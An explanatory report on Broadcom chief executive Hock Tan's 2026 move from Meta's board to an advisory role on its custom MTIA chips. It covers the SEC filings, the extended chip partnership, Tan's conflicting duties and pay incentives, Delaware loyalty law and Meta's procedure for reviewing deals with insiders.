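# Hock Tan's move from Meta's board to adviser on its custom chips in 2026

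## Who is Hock Tan, and what does Broadcom do for Meta?

Hock Tan is the president and chief executive of Broadcom, a US company that sells networking chips and infrastructure software and also designs custom chips for individual customers' workloads. Broadcom helps to make custom chips for Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. From February 2024 until May 2026, Tan also sat on Meta's board of directors, which supervises the company's management. In April 2026, he declined to stand for another term, the two companies extended their chip partnership through 2029, and Meta said that he would become an adviser on its custom chips.

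### Tan's career and the 2024 appointment

Tan worked in finance and general management before he moved into chips. According to the press release on his appointment (Meta, 2024), he was managing director of Hume Industries in Malaysia from 1983, managing director of a Singapore venture capital fund from 1988, and vice president of finance at the computer maker Commodore from 1992 to 1994. He had earlier held senior posts at PepsiCo and General Motors. The first chip company in the release is Integrated Circuit Systems, which he ran from 1999 to 2005. He then chaired another, Integrated Device Technology, and has led Broadcom since March 2006.

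Meta announced Tan's appointment to its board on 14 February 2024, together with that of John Arnold, an energy investor. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said the company was working towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area). He said directors with "deep expertise in silicon and energy infrastructure" would help it get there, Tan with silicon and Arnold with energy.

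The release gave Tan's title at Broadcom without mentioning that Broadcom was already helping Meta design chips. Zuckerberg's stated reason is plausible, but the expertise he wanted on the board was also more or less what Broadcom sold.

### Why Meta wants its own chips

Most large AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do almost any kind of calculation. Nvidia is the leading maker. SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026) explains that a custom chip is smaller and cheaper to make because it handles only a narrow range of tasks. Custom chips therefore suit a company that does the same few things on an enormous scale, but not one with varied or unpredictable work.

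Every time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta's software picks which posts, videos and advertisements to show. One model cuts about a million candidates down to thousands, a second narrows those further, and a third ranks the last hundred or so. Running a finished model like this is called inference, and building it from data is called training. Meta's family of in-house chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), is named after both tasks, although the early chips did only inference.

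The best evidence that the bargain saves Meta money comes from its own engineers. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn et al., 2025) gives two motives for the programme, cost and the risk of "unpredictable GPU supplies". It reports that Meta's second chip cut the total cost of ownership, meaning purchase plus running costs, by an average of 44% against GPUs. That average covers only models Meta had already moved onto the chip, and presumably Meta moved the ones that suited it. The saving is also more in money than in electricity. All nine models for which the paper gives results did more work per dollar than on GPUs, but four did less work per watt.

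That chip had a hard limit, too. Its designers settled on it before ChatGPT set off the boom in large language models, and it could not run even a small one fast enough to be useful. Cherney (2026), in *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips*, reported for Reuters that Meta had also struggled with its long-standing ambition to make a chip for training generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. So Meta goes on buying. Meta (2026), in a March newsroom post, called this a "portfolio approach": its own chips for the work that suits them, other companies' chips for the rest. The purchases are large. By April, SiliconANGLE noted, Meta had committed to millions of Nvidia chips and to six gigawatts' worth from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. (Buyers count AI hardware by the electrical power it draws, and a gigawatt is a billion watts.)

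Meta also wants to depend less on outside chipmakers, a motive that Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) lists alongside cost. Each MTIA chip that replaces a GPU makes Meta less dependent on Nvidia, but Meta still relies on Broadcom, another outside chipmaker, to help build MTIA chips.

### One chip, from specification to installation

Meta's engineers have described one chip, the MTIA 300, in some detail. It was designed to train recommendation models. These models are mostly giant lookup tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, post or advertisement and can make up more than 99% of a model. Meta has to spread such a model over many chips, which then spend much of their time passing numbers to one another. On a GPU, that traffic competes with the training computation for the same circuits.

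Meta designed the specification around this bottleneck. An August post on its engineering site (Meta, 2026) describes twelve network connections inside the chip's package and sixteen small "message engines" that handle the traffic, so that the 72 main processing units can keep calculating. The engineers write that heavy traffic slows the calculation by less than 0.5%, compared with over 20% in some cases on a GPU. For a 150-billion-parameter recommendation model spread over 40 chips, communication ran 3.9 times faster than on an equivalent GPU cluster, but the post gives no figure for the whole training run.

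Choosing the workload, deciding what the chip should be good at and writing the software that runs on it are Meta's part of the job. Broadcom's part is harder to pin down. Meta (2026), in its April announcement of the extended partnership, named three areas:

- Chip design. In custom-chip work this commonly includes layout, which means turning a description of what the circuits should do into an exact map of where they sit on the silicon.
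- Advanced packaging, which joins separate pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. The MTIA 300 has one piece for computing, two for networking and several stacks of memory.
- Networking, in particular the Ethernet technology that links thousands of chips into a cluster.

Broadcom does this work on what it calls its XPU platform, a base technology for building custom AI chips for different customers.

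The companies have not said how much of any one chip is Broadcom's work. Cherney wrote in March that Meta contracts Broadcom for "some elements of the designs", and that Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, did not specify which chips. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), a post by Song and four colleagues published the same day, described the whole family as the product of a "close partnership with Broadcom". Both descriptions can be true, though the first suggests a smaller role. The August post on the MTIA 300 does not mention Broadcom. Broadcom may be responsible for that chip's two networking pieces, given its strength in Ethernet, but this is a guess.

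Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures the chip rather than Meta or Broadcom. According to Jon Peddie Research, Broadcom designs custom chips jointly with its large customers and then coordinates their production at TSMC. Those customers therefore rely on Broadcom to arrange manufacturing as well as for engineering. Jon Peddie Research also lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, which compete with Meta in AI, among Broadcom's customers. A later MTIA chip, code-named Iris, has a similar set of suppliers: Broadcom for design, TSMC for manufacture and Samsung for memory (IEEE ComSoc, 2026, drawing on Reuters).

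Once the chips reach Meta's data centres, Meta takes over again and still has a lot of work to do. Meta's posts give no comparable account of this work for the MTIA 300, but Coburn and colleagues describe it for the chip's predecessor. Meta tested about 3,000 chips at three speeds and found that they ran safely at 1.35 gigahertz, above the 1.1 gigahertz in the design. It found memory errors on 24% of an early sample of 1,700 servers and had to switch on an error-correction system that reduced the chip's throughput by 10 to 15%. It then split live user traffic between MTIA chips and GPUs and compared measures ranging from response times to advertising revenue before switching over to the new chip.

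Owning the design helped Meta fix faults. When some servers under heavy load lost contact with their chips, Meta's engineers traced the problem to a deadlock, in which parts of the system were each waiting for another, and fixed it by changing the chip's built-in software. In 2024 Meta released 23 such software updates across its fleet, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from outside suppliers. This ability to change the software itself is probably the strongest practical sense in which the chips are Meta's own, regardless of who designed the circuits.

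### The MTIA line in March and April 2026

In March 2026 Meta said it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. They were for inference, so most must be from the first two generations. On 11 March it described four more generations. The table combines purposes and dates from Meta's engineers with power and memory figures from Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*. It includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, because Meta's engineers regard it as the most important factor in generative AI inference.

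| Chip | Main purpose | Status in March 2026 | Power per module | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | In production | 800 W | 6.1 TB/s |
| MTIA 400 | General, including generative AI | Past lab testing, on the way to data centres | 1,200 W | 9.2 TB/s |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment due in early 2027 | 1,400 W | 18.4 TB/s |
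| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment due in 2027 | 1,700 W | 27.6 TB/s |

A chip often takes two years to get from design to production, and by then the AI models it was meant for may have changed. Meta therefore plans to release a new chip about every six months, which is fast for the industry, and to reuse as much as it can. The last three chips in the table fit the same racks, and engineers can upgrade the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip one at a time.

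Reports early in 2026 suggested that Meta was having trouble getting its latest chips out. Tan responded on Broadcom's March earnings call, while he was still a Meta director. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was "shipping now". He was speaking to Broadcom's investors about its own sales. His remarks fit what Meta said that month about the MTIA 300, but they are not evidence that the other three chips would arrive on time. In mid-April, The Manila Times' *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (2026) still listed the MTIA 300 as in use and three more chips as due through 2027.

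### How Meta's board works, and who controls it

The board of a US company appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and oversees strategy and major risks, but it does not run the business from day to day. Its committees check the accounts, set executives' pay and review deals with insiders. Meta's board met eight times in 2025. Tan was one of three members of its audit and privacy committee, whose duties include reviewing deals with insiders.

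Meta's directors serve one-year terms. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, a committee of independent directors recommends candidates, the full board nominates them, and shareholders vote. A director who wants to leave can therefore decline to stand again rather than resign, and the term ends at the next annual meeting, which in 2026 was on 27 May. Tan and Tracey Travis, a former finance chief of Estée Lauder, both left this way. Meta cut the board from fourteen seats to twelve rather than replace them.

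Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, mainly through a special class of share that carries ten votes instead of the usual one. He can therefore elect a board candidate even if every other shareholder is opposed. Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Meta's shares, calls such a company a "controlled company" and excuses it from some of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Meta has chosen to keep an independent majority anyway.

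The one formal check on Zuckerberg is that the board may nominate only people whom the committee of independent directors has recommended, so he cannot choose the board's nominees alone. But the committee's members, like the rest of the board, need his votes to keep their seats. The board is supposed to supervise Zuckerberg as chief executive, and he also chairs it. Tan could not have stayed a director against Zuckerberg's wishes, and the other shareholders had no power to keep or remove him.

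## What did Meta and Broadcom file and announce in April 2026?

On 8 April 2026, Tan and Tracey Travis told Meta that they would not stand for re-election. Both directors' terms ran until the annual meeting on 27 May. Meta disclosed their decisions in a Form 8-K signed on 14 April, the same day that Meta and Broadcom announced their extended chip partnership. Meta's proxy statement followed on 16 April.

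### The 8-K and the rule behind it

A Form 8-K is a short report that a US listed company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, soon after certain events. Each numbered item on the form covers one kind of event. Meta used Item 5.02(b), which, under the SEC's *Form 8-K* (2004), covers a director's resignation, retirement or removal, as well as a decision not to seek another term. Meta had to report the event and its date but did not have to give a reason.

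In its 8-K, Meta mentioned neither Broadcom nor an advisory role. Not much follows from that, since the item called for neither.

Item 5.02(a) requires much more when a director leaves because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement. The company must describe the disagreement, list the director's committee seats and attach anything the director has written to the company about it. It must also show the director its account by the day it files. If the director disputes that account in writing, the company must file the reply within two business days.

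The SEC's staff interpret "disagreement" broadly. Their guidance, which the accounting firm PwC reproduces, cites a 2007 case involving Hewlett-Packard in which a dispute over boardroom procedure counted as a disagreement. The dispute concerned how the chairman and other board members had dealt with a director accused of leaking information, and the board's decision to ask that director to resign. So if Tan had left because he objected to how Meta's board was handling his ties to Broadcom, Meta would probably have had to file under 5.02(a) and explain the disagreement.

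Meta filed under 5.02(b) instead, in effect stating that it knew of no such disagreement with Tan or Travis. This is Meta's own account, though a false statement would have broken the SEC's rules.

The filing does not show whose idea the departure was. Under SEC staff guidance (2017), a company need not file an 8-K when it decides not to renominate a director, but it must file one if the director tells it that he or she refuses to stand for re-election, whether or not the company had offered a nomination. The 8-K therefore fits equally well whether Tan made up his own mind or stepped aside after a conversation about whether he should.

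### Counting the four days

The company has four business days from the event to file. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a law firm's guide for listed companies, explains that day one is the first business day after the event. For Tan and Travis the count runs:

- Thursday 9 April, day one
- Friday 10 April, day two
- Monday 13 April, day three
- Tuesday 14 April, day four

No federal holiday fell in between, so 14 April was the last day allowed. Meta had to start submitting the form by 5:30 p.m. Eastern time for it to count as filed that day, and the SEC grants no extensions. WilmerHale, which does legal work for Meta, counts the days this way, and so does the SEC. In the SEC's example, a shareholder meeting that ends on a Tuesday starts a period that ends the following Monday.

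A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that it is often hard to tell when the period for disclosing a director's departure begins. The SEC staff's view is that it begins when the director communicates a refusal to stand for re-election. Tan and Meta could have discussed his leaving for weeks before that without having to disclose it, so he gave notice on 8 April but may have decided earlier.

A company can skip an 8-K if it discloses the same news in its proxy statement by the form's deadline. Meta published its proxy statement on 16 April, two days after the deadline, so it had to file the 8-K. Had the two directors given notice on Friday 10 April, the deadline would have been 16 April, and Meta could have disclosed Tan's departure in the proxy statement instead.

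Meta may have used all four business days it had to file the 8-K so that the departure and the deal would come out together. Filing on 9 April would have meant disclosing that Broadcom's chief executive was leaving Meta's board five days before the companies were ready to explain why. If the announcement had slipped past 14 April, Meta would have had to disclose the departure without it. But many companies routinely use the whole filing period, and neither company has explained the timing.

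Travis gave notice on the same day as Tan, and nothing Meta published connects her departure with Broadcom. The shared date may be due to Meta's annual timetable. Meta had to settle its list of nominees before sending out the proxy statement on 16 April, so directors who did not want to be nominated had to say so by then. This can explain why Tan gave notice in early April, but not why he wanted to leave or why Meta wanted him to.

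### The joint announcement

Meta did give a reason in its announcement of 14 April. Under the heading "Hock Tan Transition to Advisor", it wrote that, given "the scale of this expanded partnership", Tan would leave the board and become an adviser. He would provide guidance on Meta's custom silicon roadmap, its plan for future chips, and "help shape the future of our infrastructure investments".

Meta's description of Tan's role also covers infrastructure investments, a broader category than custom chips that could include data centres, networks and chips Meta buys from other companies. Most press accounts described him as an adviser on custom chips, which is accurate but incomplete.

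"Scale" is also a vague reason. The natural reading is that a bigger contract made it more awkward for Broadcom's chief executive to sit on Meta's board, where he was a member of the committee that reviews deals with insiders. Meta did not say this in the announcement, nor did it use the words "conflict of interest" or cite any law or exchange rule that required Tan to leave.

News organisations differed on how closely Tan's departure was tied to the deal. Reuters reported that he would leave the board "as part of the deal", which suggests that his departure was one of the terms and goes further than Meta's wording. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) treated the two separately and reported that he would leave when his term expired at the annual meeting. Bloomberg's version is closer to the documents. The partnership could be the reason for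 his departure without the contract requiring it, and neither company has published the contract.

In the announcement, Tan, as chief executive of Broadcom, called the first MTIA deployment "just the beginning" of a longer roadmap and praised his company's "unmatched leadership in AI networking". He was also a Meta director and remained one for another six weeks, so the companies must have negotiated at least most of the agreement while he was on the board.

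### The terms of the deal

The agreement includes a commitment of more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, which Meta called the first phase of a "sustained, multi-gigawatt rollout". According to SiliconANGLE, Meta committed to deploying that quantity of MTIA chips in its own data centres. For comparison, Meta had already agreed to take six gigawatts' worth of chips from AMD.

A gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 US homes on average, according to Reuters. It could run at most about 830,000 MTIA 400 modules, which draw 1,200 watts each, or 590,000 MTIA 500 modules, which draw 1,700. The real numbers would be lower because the other equipment in the racks also needs power. The companies have not said how they would split the order between models.

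The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) reports that the agreement runs through 2029 and that the new chips will be the first custom AI chips made on a 2-nanometre process. Meta's post includes neither detail. The term "2-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer to the size of any particular part. Newer generations generally fit more circuits into the same area and use less power for the same work.

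In March, Meta had described its chips only as far as 2027, so an agreement through 2029 presumably covers generations it has not yet described. The 2-nanometre chips may be among them. At its planned pace of about one new chip every six months, Meta would have time for several.

The agreement also covers Broadcom's networking technology, so Broadcom stands to gain from the size of Meta's AI clusters as well as the number of MTIA chips in them.

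Everything after the first gigawatt is a plan. Zuckerberg spoke of "multiple gigawatts over time", but Meta attached the usual warning that readers should not rely on forward-looking statements as predictions and that it takes on no duty to update them. It gave no price, delivery schedule or penalty for falling short. Bloomberg Law called the partnership "multibillion-dollar", citing an unnamed person familiar with it who expected the rollout to be worth billions of dollars. A gigawatt of AI hardware is almost certainly worth that much, but the figure is too vague to show how much more Broadcom will earn from Meta than before.

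### The proxy statement and the smaller board

Meta's proxy statement, titled *Schedule 14A Information* (2026) in the SEC's copy, opens with a letter in which Zuckerberg thanks three people for their service on the board. He writes that Tan and Travis "will be retiring from our board" at the end of their terms. The third, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board in 2025, and Zuckerberg describes her current job in Meta's management. He does not mention Tan's next role, which Meta had announced two days earlier.

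"Retiring" is a conventional word for a director who does not stand for re-election, and Zuckerberg also used it for Travis. In Tan's case it could mislead a shareholder who read only the letter, because he was not retiring from Broadcom and was about to start a new role at Meta.

| Document | Reason for Tan's departure | Broadcom | Advisory role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, signed 14 April | None | Absent | Absent |
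| Joint announcement, 14 April | The "scale" of the partnership | Main subject | Announced |
| Proxy statement, 16 April | None in Zuckerberg's letter, where Tan is "retiring" | Appears as a supplier, under dealings with insiders | Absent from Zuckerberg's letter |

These accounts are compatible but differ in legal weight. WilmerHale explains that information filed under Item 5.02 is subject to Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which makes companies liable for misleading statements in their filings. Meta gave its only explanation for Tan's move in a newsroom post, which is not a filing and is the least formal of the three documents. The practical difference is probably modest, because investors seldom use Section 18 and find it easier to sue under the general ban on securities fraud.

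According to Meta's proxy statement, the board shrank from fourteen seats to twelve at the annual meeting, and all twelve nominees were already directors. They include the heads of Stripe, Dropbox and DoorDash, a former US ambassador and the president of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, but none of their biographies lists a job at a chip company. Meta did not replace Tan's knowledge of chips on the board, which may be part of why it wanted to keep him as an adviser.

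The change was sharper on the audit and privacy committee. Tan and Travis had been two of its three members. Only the chair, Nancy Killefer, a former senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, stayed on. The board appointed two existing directors to join her from May:

- Peggy Alford, finance chief of eBay, who also chairs the committee that handles pay and nominations. She qualifies under SEC rules as an audit committee financial expert, as Killefer does.
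- John Arnold, the energy investor who had joined the board together with Tan. He also sits on the risk and strategy committee, whose duties include assessing strategic partnerships.

### The meeting on 27 May

The annual meeting was an audio webcast at 10 a.m. Pacific time. Anyone who held Meta shares on 1 April, a week before Tan gave notice, could vote. Shareholders had twelve directors to elect, an auditor to approve and ten shareholder proposals to vote on, covering subjects from child safety to Meta's two classes of share. None of the items concerned Broadcom or Tan's new role, though shareholders could submit questions. Zuckerberg held most of the votes, so he could have decided any vote on Tan's move himself.

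### The adviser's missing terms

In the 8-K, the announcement and the proxy statement, Meta did not say whether it would pay Tan as an adviser, or how much. It also did not say how long the appointment would last or when it would start, although it will probably start when his term as a director ends. Meta published no contract and did not say whether one exists. Nor did it give any confidentiality terms, which would show what Tan may see of Meta's plans and what he may share with his colleagues at Broadcom.

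The 8-K rules help explain the gap. When a board appoints a director between annual meetings, the company must describe the director's pay, and SEC staff require this even if the pay package is standard. Item 5.02 covers directors and certain senior executives but not outside advisers, so Meta could announce Tan's new job in two sentences without describing his pay.

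## How did Tan's duties to Meta and Broadcom conflict, and what did Meta do about it?

While he sat on Meta's board, Tan owed loyalty to two companies on opposite sides of the same contracts. He had to put Meta's interests first as a Meta director, and Broadcom's first as its chief executive and a Broadcom director. Much of a Meta director's work has nothing to do with chips and posed no conflict. The two duties conflicted over whether Meta should use Broadcom at all, how much it bought and at what price, and over Tan's knowledge of each company's plans.

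### Price and volume

Meta reported in its proxy statement that it buys components from Broadcom, some directly and some indirectly, and also pays it for design, development and engineering. A lower price for any of these saves Meta as much as it costs Broadcom.

Quantity matters as much as price. Broadcom would like large, early orders that are hard to cancel, but Meta has reason to want the opposite because its needs may change before a chip reaches production.

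In the April 2026 agreement, Meta committed to more than a gigawatt of capacity. A director looking after Meta's interests would have asked whether that was too much, how the price compared with that of GPUs, and what it would cost Meta to back out. But a chief executive looking after Broadcom's interests would not have wanted anyone to press those questions very hard. Outsiders cannot judge which company got the better bargain without knowing the price and any cancellation terms.

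### Choice of supplier

Instead of using Broadcom, Meta can buy more GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, hire another company to help with MTIA, or do more of the design itself. Its directors have some influence over this choice. Robert Kimmitt, who leads the board's independent directors, told shareholders in a letter that the board had overseen the growth of Meta's AI infrastructure in 2025, including "key strategic and financial transactions". He did not list these transactions, but a board would normally discuss a purchase as large as Meta's from AMD.

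Each gigawatt Meta buys from AMD could be one fewer that it needs from MTIA, so Broadcom's chief executive would prefer Meta to buy less from AMD. The trade-off is not strict, since Meta is buying from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom at the same time. Meta went ahead with the AMD purchase and has published nothing to suggest that Tan argued against it.

This kind of conflict is hard to police. Tan has no known stake in AMD, so Meta's rules on deals with insiders do not cover a contract between Meta and AMD. But because AMD competes with Broadcom, he had an interest in Meta not signing one. Unless Meta's board asked him to leave the room whenever it discussed Broadcom's competitors, only his own sense of duty could stop him from acting on that interest.

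The same goes for work that Meta might do itself. If Meta's engineers had proposed to take over the chip layout from Broadcom, and Tan had told the board that this was harder than it looked, he might well have been right, but he would also have been protecting Broadcom's revenue. Directors without a background in chips could hardly have judged his advice for themselves. In March 2026 he made a related argument to Broadcom's investors, which was reasonable but also promoted Broadcom's business. He said customers "need the best chip that is around" because they were competing with other AI developers and with Nvidia, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026).

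### What Tan knew, and about whom

Meta's rivals Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are, like Meta itself, among Broadcom's six largest customers, according to CRN. On Broadcom's earnings call of 4 March 2026, Tan gave investors an idea of the amounts:

- Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with Broadcom's help. In the transcript that VectorShift (2026) published, Tan described strong demand for the seventh generation, Ironwood, and expected still more for later ones.
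- Anthropic uses Google's TPUs. Tan expected it to buy one gigawatt's worth in 2026 and more than three in 2027, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
- OpenAI has been developing its own chips with Broadcom. Tan expected it to install more than a gigawatt of the first generation in 2027.

Broadcom was also designing chips for Google and OpenAI, and both companies would like to know what Meta is planning. According to Kimmitt's letter, Meta's board oversaw the development of the company's most advanced AI models and its investment in infrastructure. Directors also received detailed briefings from Meta's specialists. Tan could not share what he heard with the Broadcom colleagues working on Google's and OpenAI's chips, even where it would have helped them.

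Tan also had to keep secrets from Meta. He knew roughly when Google and OpenAI would get their next chips and how many they had ordered, which Meta's other directors would have found very useful when deciding how much to spend. A director should normally share information relevant to the board's decisions, but Tan could not share this because Broadcom presumably owes its customers confidentiality.

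Broadcom was helping to design Meta's MTIA chips, so it already knew their specifications and had a fair idea of the volumes. As a Meta director, Tan could add knowledge of the company's bargaining position: how much it was prepared to spend, how pleased it was with AMD, and how soon its own engineers might manage without Broadcom. A supplier negotiating a contract through 2029 would find that more valuable than any technical detail.

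Tan's duties could also conflict over which customer got its chips first. TSMC manufactures chips for all these customers, and when its capacity is short, making a gigawatt of chips for Anthropic may delay a gigawatt for Meta. A Meta director would want Meta to come first, but Broadcom's chief executive has to weigh Meta's needs against those of Google and the others.

### What Tan told Broadcom's investors about Meta

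Tan discussed Meta's plans on the same March call. He denied analysts' reports that MTIA had stalled and said that with the next generation of chips "we will scale to multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond", according to VectorShift's transcript. SiliconANGLE reported the figure as Meta's target. In the transcript it reads more like Broadcom's forecast of its shipments, although a forecast of that size would have to rest on what Meta had told Broadcom.

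Meta announced its "multi-gigawatt rollout" with Broadcom on 14 April. Tan, who was then a Meta director, had told Broadcom's investors about the scale of the plan nearly six weeks earlier.

There is no evidence that Tan misused confidential information, and his remark was probably not as bad as it looks. As Meta's supplier, Broadcom would know roughly how much Meta meant to order, so Tan need not have used anything he had learned in Meta's boardroom. Meta may also have cleared the remark in advance, and it stood to benefit from a denial that its chips were in trouble.

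Listeners could not tell whether Tan was speaking as Meta's supplier or as a member of its board. A supplier who contradicts analysts about a customer's plans is giving an informed opinion, but investors may reasonably give it more weight if he also sits on the customer's board, whether or not he is drawing on what he heard there. Tan also had a large personal interest in reassuring Broadcom's shareholders.

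### What Tan stood to gain from each company

Meta paid Tan $543,272 as a director in 2025, with $122,000 in cash and the rest in restricted stock units (RSUs), shares that a company hands over in stages while the recipient stays in the job. As of 1 April 2026, Meta counted him as owning 3,162 of its shares, including 2,395 he already held and 767 due within sixty days. They were worth about $2.2 million at $702 a share, the price Meta used to value its directors' 2025 awards.

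Leaving the board probably cost Tan a little money. About 1,170 of the RSUs from his appointment were due to vest after May 2026, but only if he was still a director. They were worth roughly $800,000 at the same price. Meta cancelled Dina Powell McCormick's unvested units when she left the board in December 2025.

His interests in Broadcom are far larger. Broadcom's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists him as the owner of 908,474 shares, worth about $336 million at the 31 October 2025 closing price of $369.63. In its 2023 fiscal year, Broadcom also granted him performance stock units, which become shares only if the company meets certain targets. Based on Broadcom's performance up to November 2025, that award amounted to ten million shares, worth $3.7 billion and due to vest in October 2027.

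A newer award ties Tan's pay directly to AI sales. Broadcom's independent directors granted it on 3 September 2025, when he had been on Meta's board for a year and a half. The target is 610,521 shares, but the number he gets depends on Broadcom's AI revenue over its best four consecutive quarters in fiscal 2028 through 2030, a period that starts in about November 2027. The payout rises in a straight line between the revenue levels Broadcom set, which gives the $75 billion row below.

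| AI revenue in the best four quarters | Payout | Shares | Value at $369.63 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion or less | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| $75 billion | 50% | 305,261 | $113 million |
| $90 billion (target) | 100% | 610,521 | $226 million |
| $105 billion | 200% | 1,221,042 | $451 million |
| $120 billion or more | 300% | 1,831,563 | $677 million |

Tan must also stay at Broadcom until the end of fiscal 2030. If he resigns earlier without what the award calls "good reason", he loses all of it. Once the three years have begun, he can keep a proportionate part if Broadcom dismisses him without cause or if he resigns for good reason, dies or becomes permanently disabled. Special terms apply if another company takes over Broadcom.

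When Broadcom set the targets, it expected about $20 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2025, so Tan would earn nothing unless that figure more than tripled. By March 2026 the targets looked more attainable, and CRN was writing of Tan's "$100B Chip Vision". If AI revenue reached $100 billion over four quarters in the period, he would receive 167% of his target award, or just over a million shares.

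Sales to Meta count toward the AI revenue used to measure the award. Broadcom defines AI revenue as revenue from its technologies and products that customers use, or expect to use, for AI. The definition includes custom accelerators, networking, and racks built around Broadcom's XPU chips, and it does not exclude any customer. MTIA chips are custom accelerators, and the April agreement also covers networking, so both parts of the agreement qualify. The agreement runs through 2029, which covers a little over two of the three years in which Broadcom will measure the award.

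Meta's orders alone will not earn Tan the award, which pays nothing until Broadcom's AI revenue passes $60 billion. Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025. But above the $60 billion threshold, each extra billion dollars of revenue earns Tan about 20,350 shares, worth $7.5 million, nearly fourteen times what Meta paid him in 2025. The rate doubles above $90 billion.

To compare the two sides with a made-up example, suppose Broadcom charged Meta $100 million more for the same chips during its best four quarters, and ignore tax.

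- As a Meta shareholder, Tan would bear about $125 of the cost.
- Through the Broadcom shares he already owns, his part of the gain would be about $19,000. Counting the ten million shares from the fiscal 2023 award, it would be about $230,000.
- The 2025 award would bring him a further $750,000 if AI revenue was between $60 billion and $90 billion, or $1.5 million if it was between $90 billion and $120 billion.

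Companies give directors shares so that they gain and lose along with other shareholders. Tan held far too few Meta shares for this to work in anything involving Broadcom, so Meta had to rely on the law, its own procedures and Tan's integrity. None of this is evidence that he favoured Broadcom.

### The duty of loyalty in Delaware law

Meta and Broadcom are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. The duty of loyalty, the stricter of the two main duties, requires a director to act in good faith for the benefit of the company and its shareholders and not to use the position to benefit himself or someone else. The duty of care requires a director to be properly informed. Meta's charter limits its directors' liability for damages as far as Delaware allows. Delaware allows this for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a disloyal director may have to pay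 damages personally.

A director who sits on two boards owes each company full loyalty. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought the rest for $21 a share. Two Signal executives who were also UOP directors had used UOP's internal information to calculate that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal, but they did not show their study to UOP's other directors. The court held that they owed UOP the same undivided loyalty as any other director and that the deal had not been fair to UOP's minority shareholders.

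Tan's situation is only partly comparable, because Signal controlled UOP, whereas Broadcom does not control Meta, and nobody has shown that Tan used Meta's information against it. But the case does illustrate the legal concern that a director who knows the most one side would pay can do great damage by telling the other side or by keeping quiet.

Delaware does not forbid a company to do business with its directors or their employers. Section 144 of its corporation law, which the state rewrote in 2025, protects such a deal from legal challenge over the conflict if it meets any one of three conditions:

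- directors with no interest in the deal approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the important facts about the deal and the conflict;
- shareholders with no interest in the deal approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote;
- the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Companies mostly rely on approval by disinterested directors because it is quicker than a shareholder vote and more certain than proving fairness to a judge. Through disclosure, the other directors learn that a colleague's advice may be slanted, and by how much. Recusal removes that colleague from the discussion and the vote, so the approval comes from directors who have only one company's interests to consider. Section 144 does not require recusal, but if the conflicted director stays in the room, it is harder to show that the others decided freely.

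Tan could step aside at Meta, but doing so at Broadcom seems much harder, because dealing with large customers is a big part of a chief executive's job. He could have left the Meta negotiations to Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, or to Mark Brazeal, the company's chief legal officer, whom Broadcom credits with leading important customer negotiations in AI. But both worked under Tan, and Broadcom has not said who negotiated with Meta.

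### How Meta reviews deals with insiders

A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its insiders, or a deal in which an insider has a material interest. Meta sets out its procedure for them in the proxy statement:

1. Anyone who wants Meta to enter into such a deal first presents it to Meta's legal department.
2. If the deal is worth more than $120,000 and the insider has a material interest in it, direct or indirect, the lawyers refer it to the audit and privacy committee.
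3. The committee reviews the deal. Without its consent, the deal may not go ahead.
4. If the insider is a member of the committee, or has ties to one, that member must step aside. Alternatively, the committee that handles pay and nominations reviews the deal instead.
5. If Meta has already made the deal without approval, the lawyers must examine it as soon as they reasonably can. The audit and privacy committee then decides whether to ratify it, amend it or cancel it.

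Tan ran Broadcom while sitting on the three-person audit and privacy committee responsible for checking Meta's deals with Broadcom. The fourth step is meant for this situation and, as written, handles it. Tan could leave the decision to the committee's other two members, Nancy Killefer and Tracey Travis, or Meta could send it to the four directors on the other committee, Peggy Alford, John Elkann, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu.

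The second option seems clearly better. It is awkward for two people to judge a third with whom they regularly check the company's accounts, and a committee without Tan would have felt less pressure to be polite. Meta could also have set up a special committee of independent directors for a contract as large as the one it signed in April 2026, as its board sometimes does for other matters, but its policy did not require it to use either committee.

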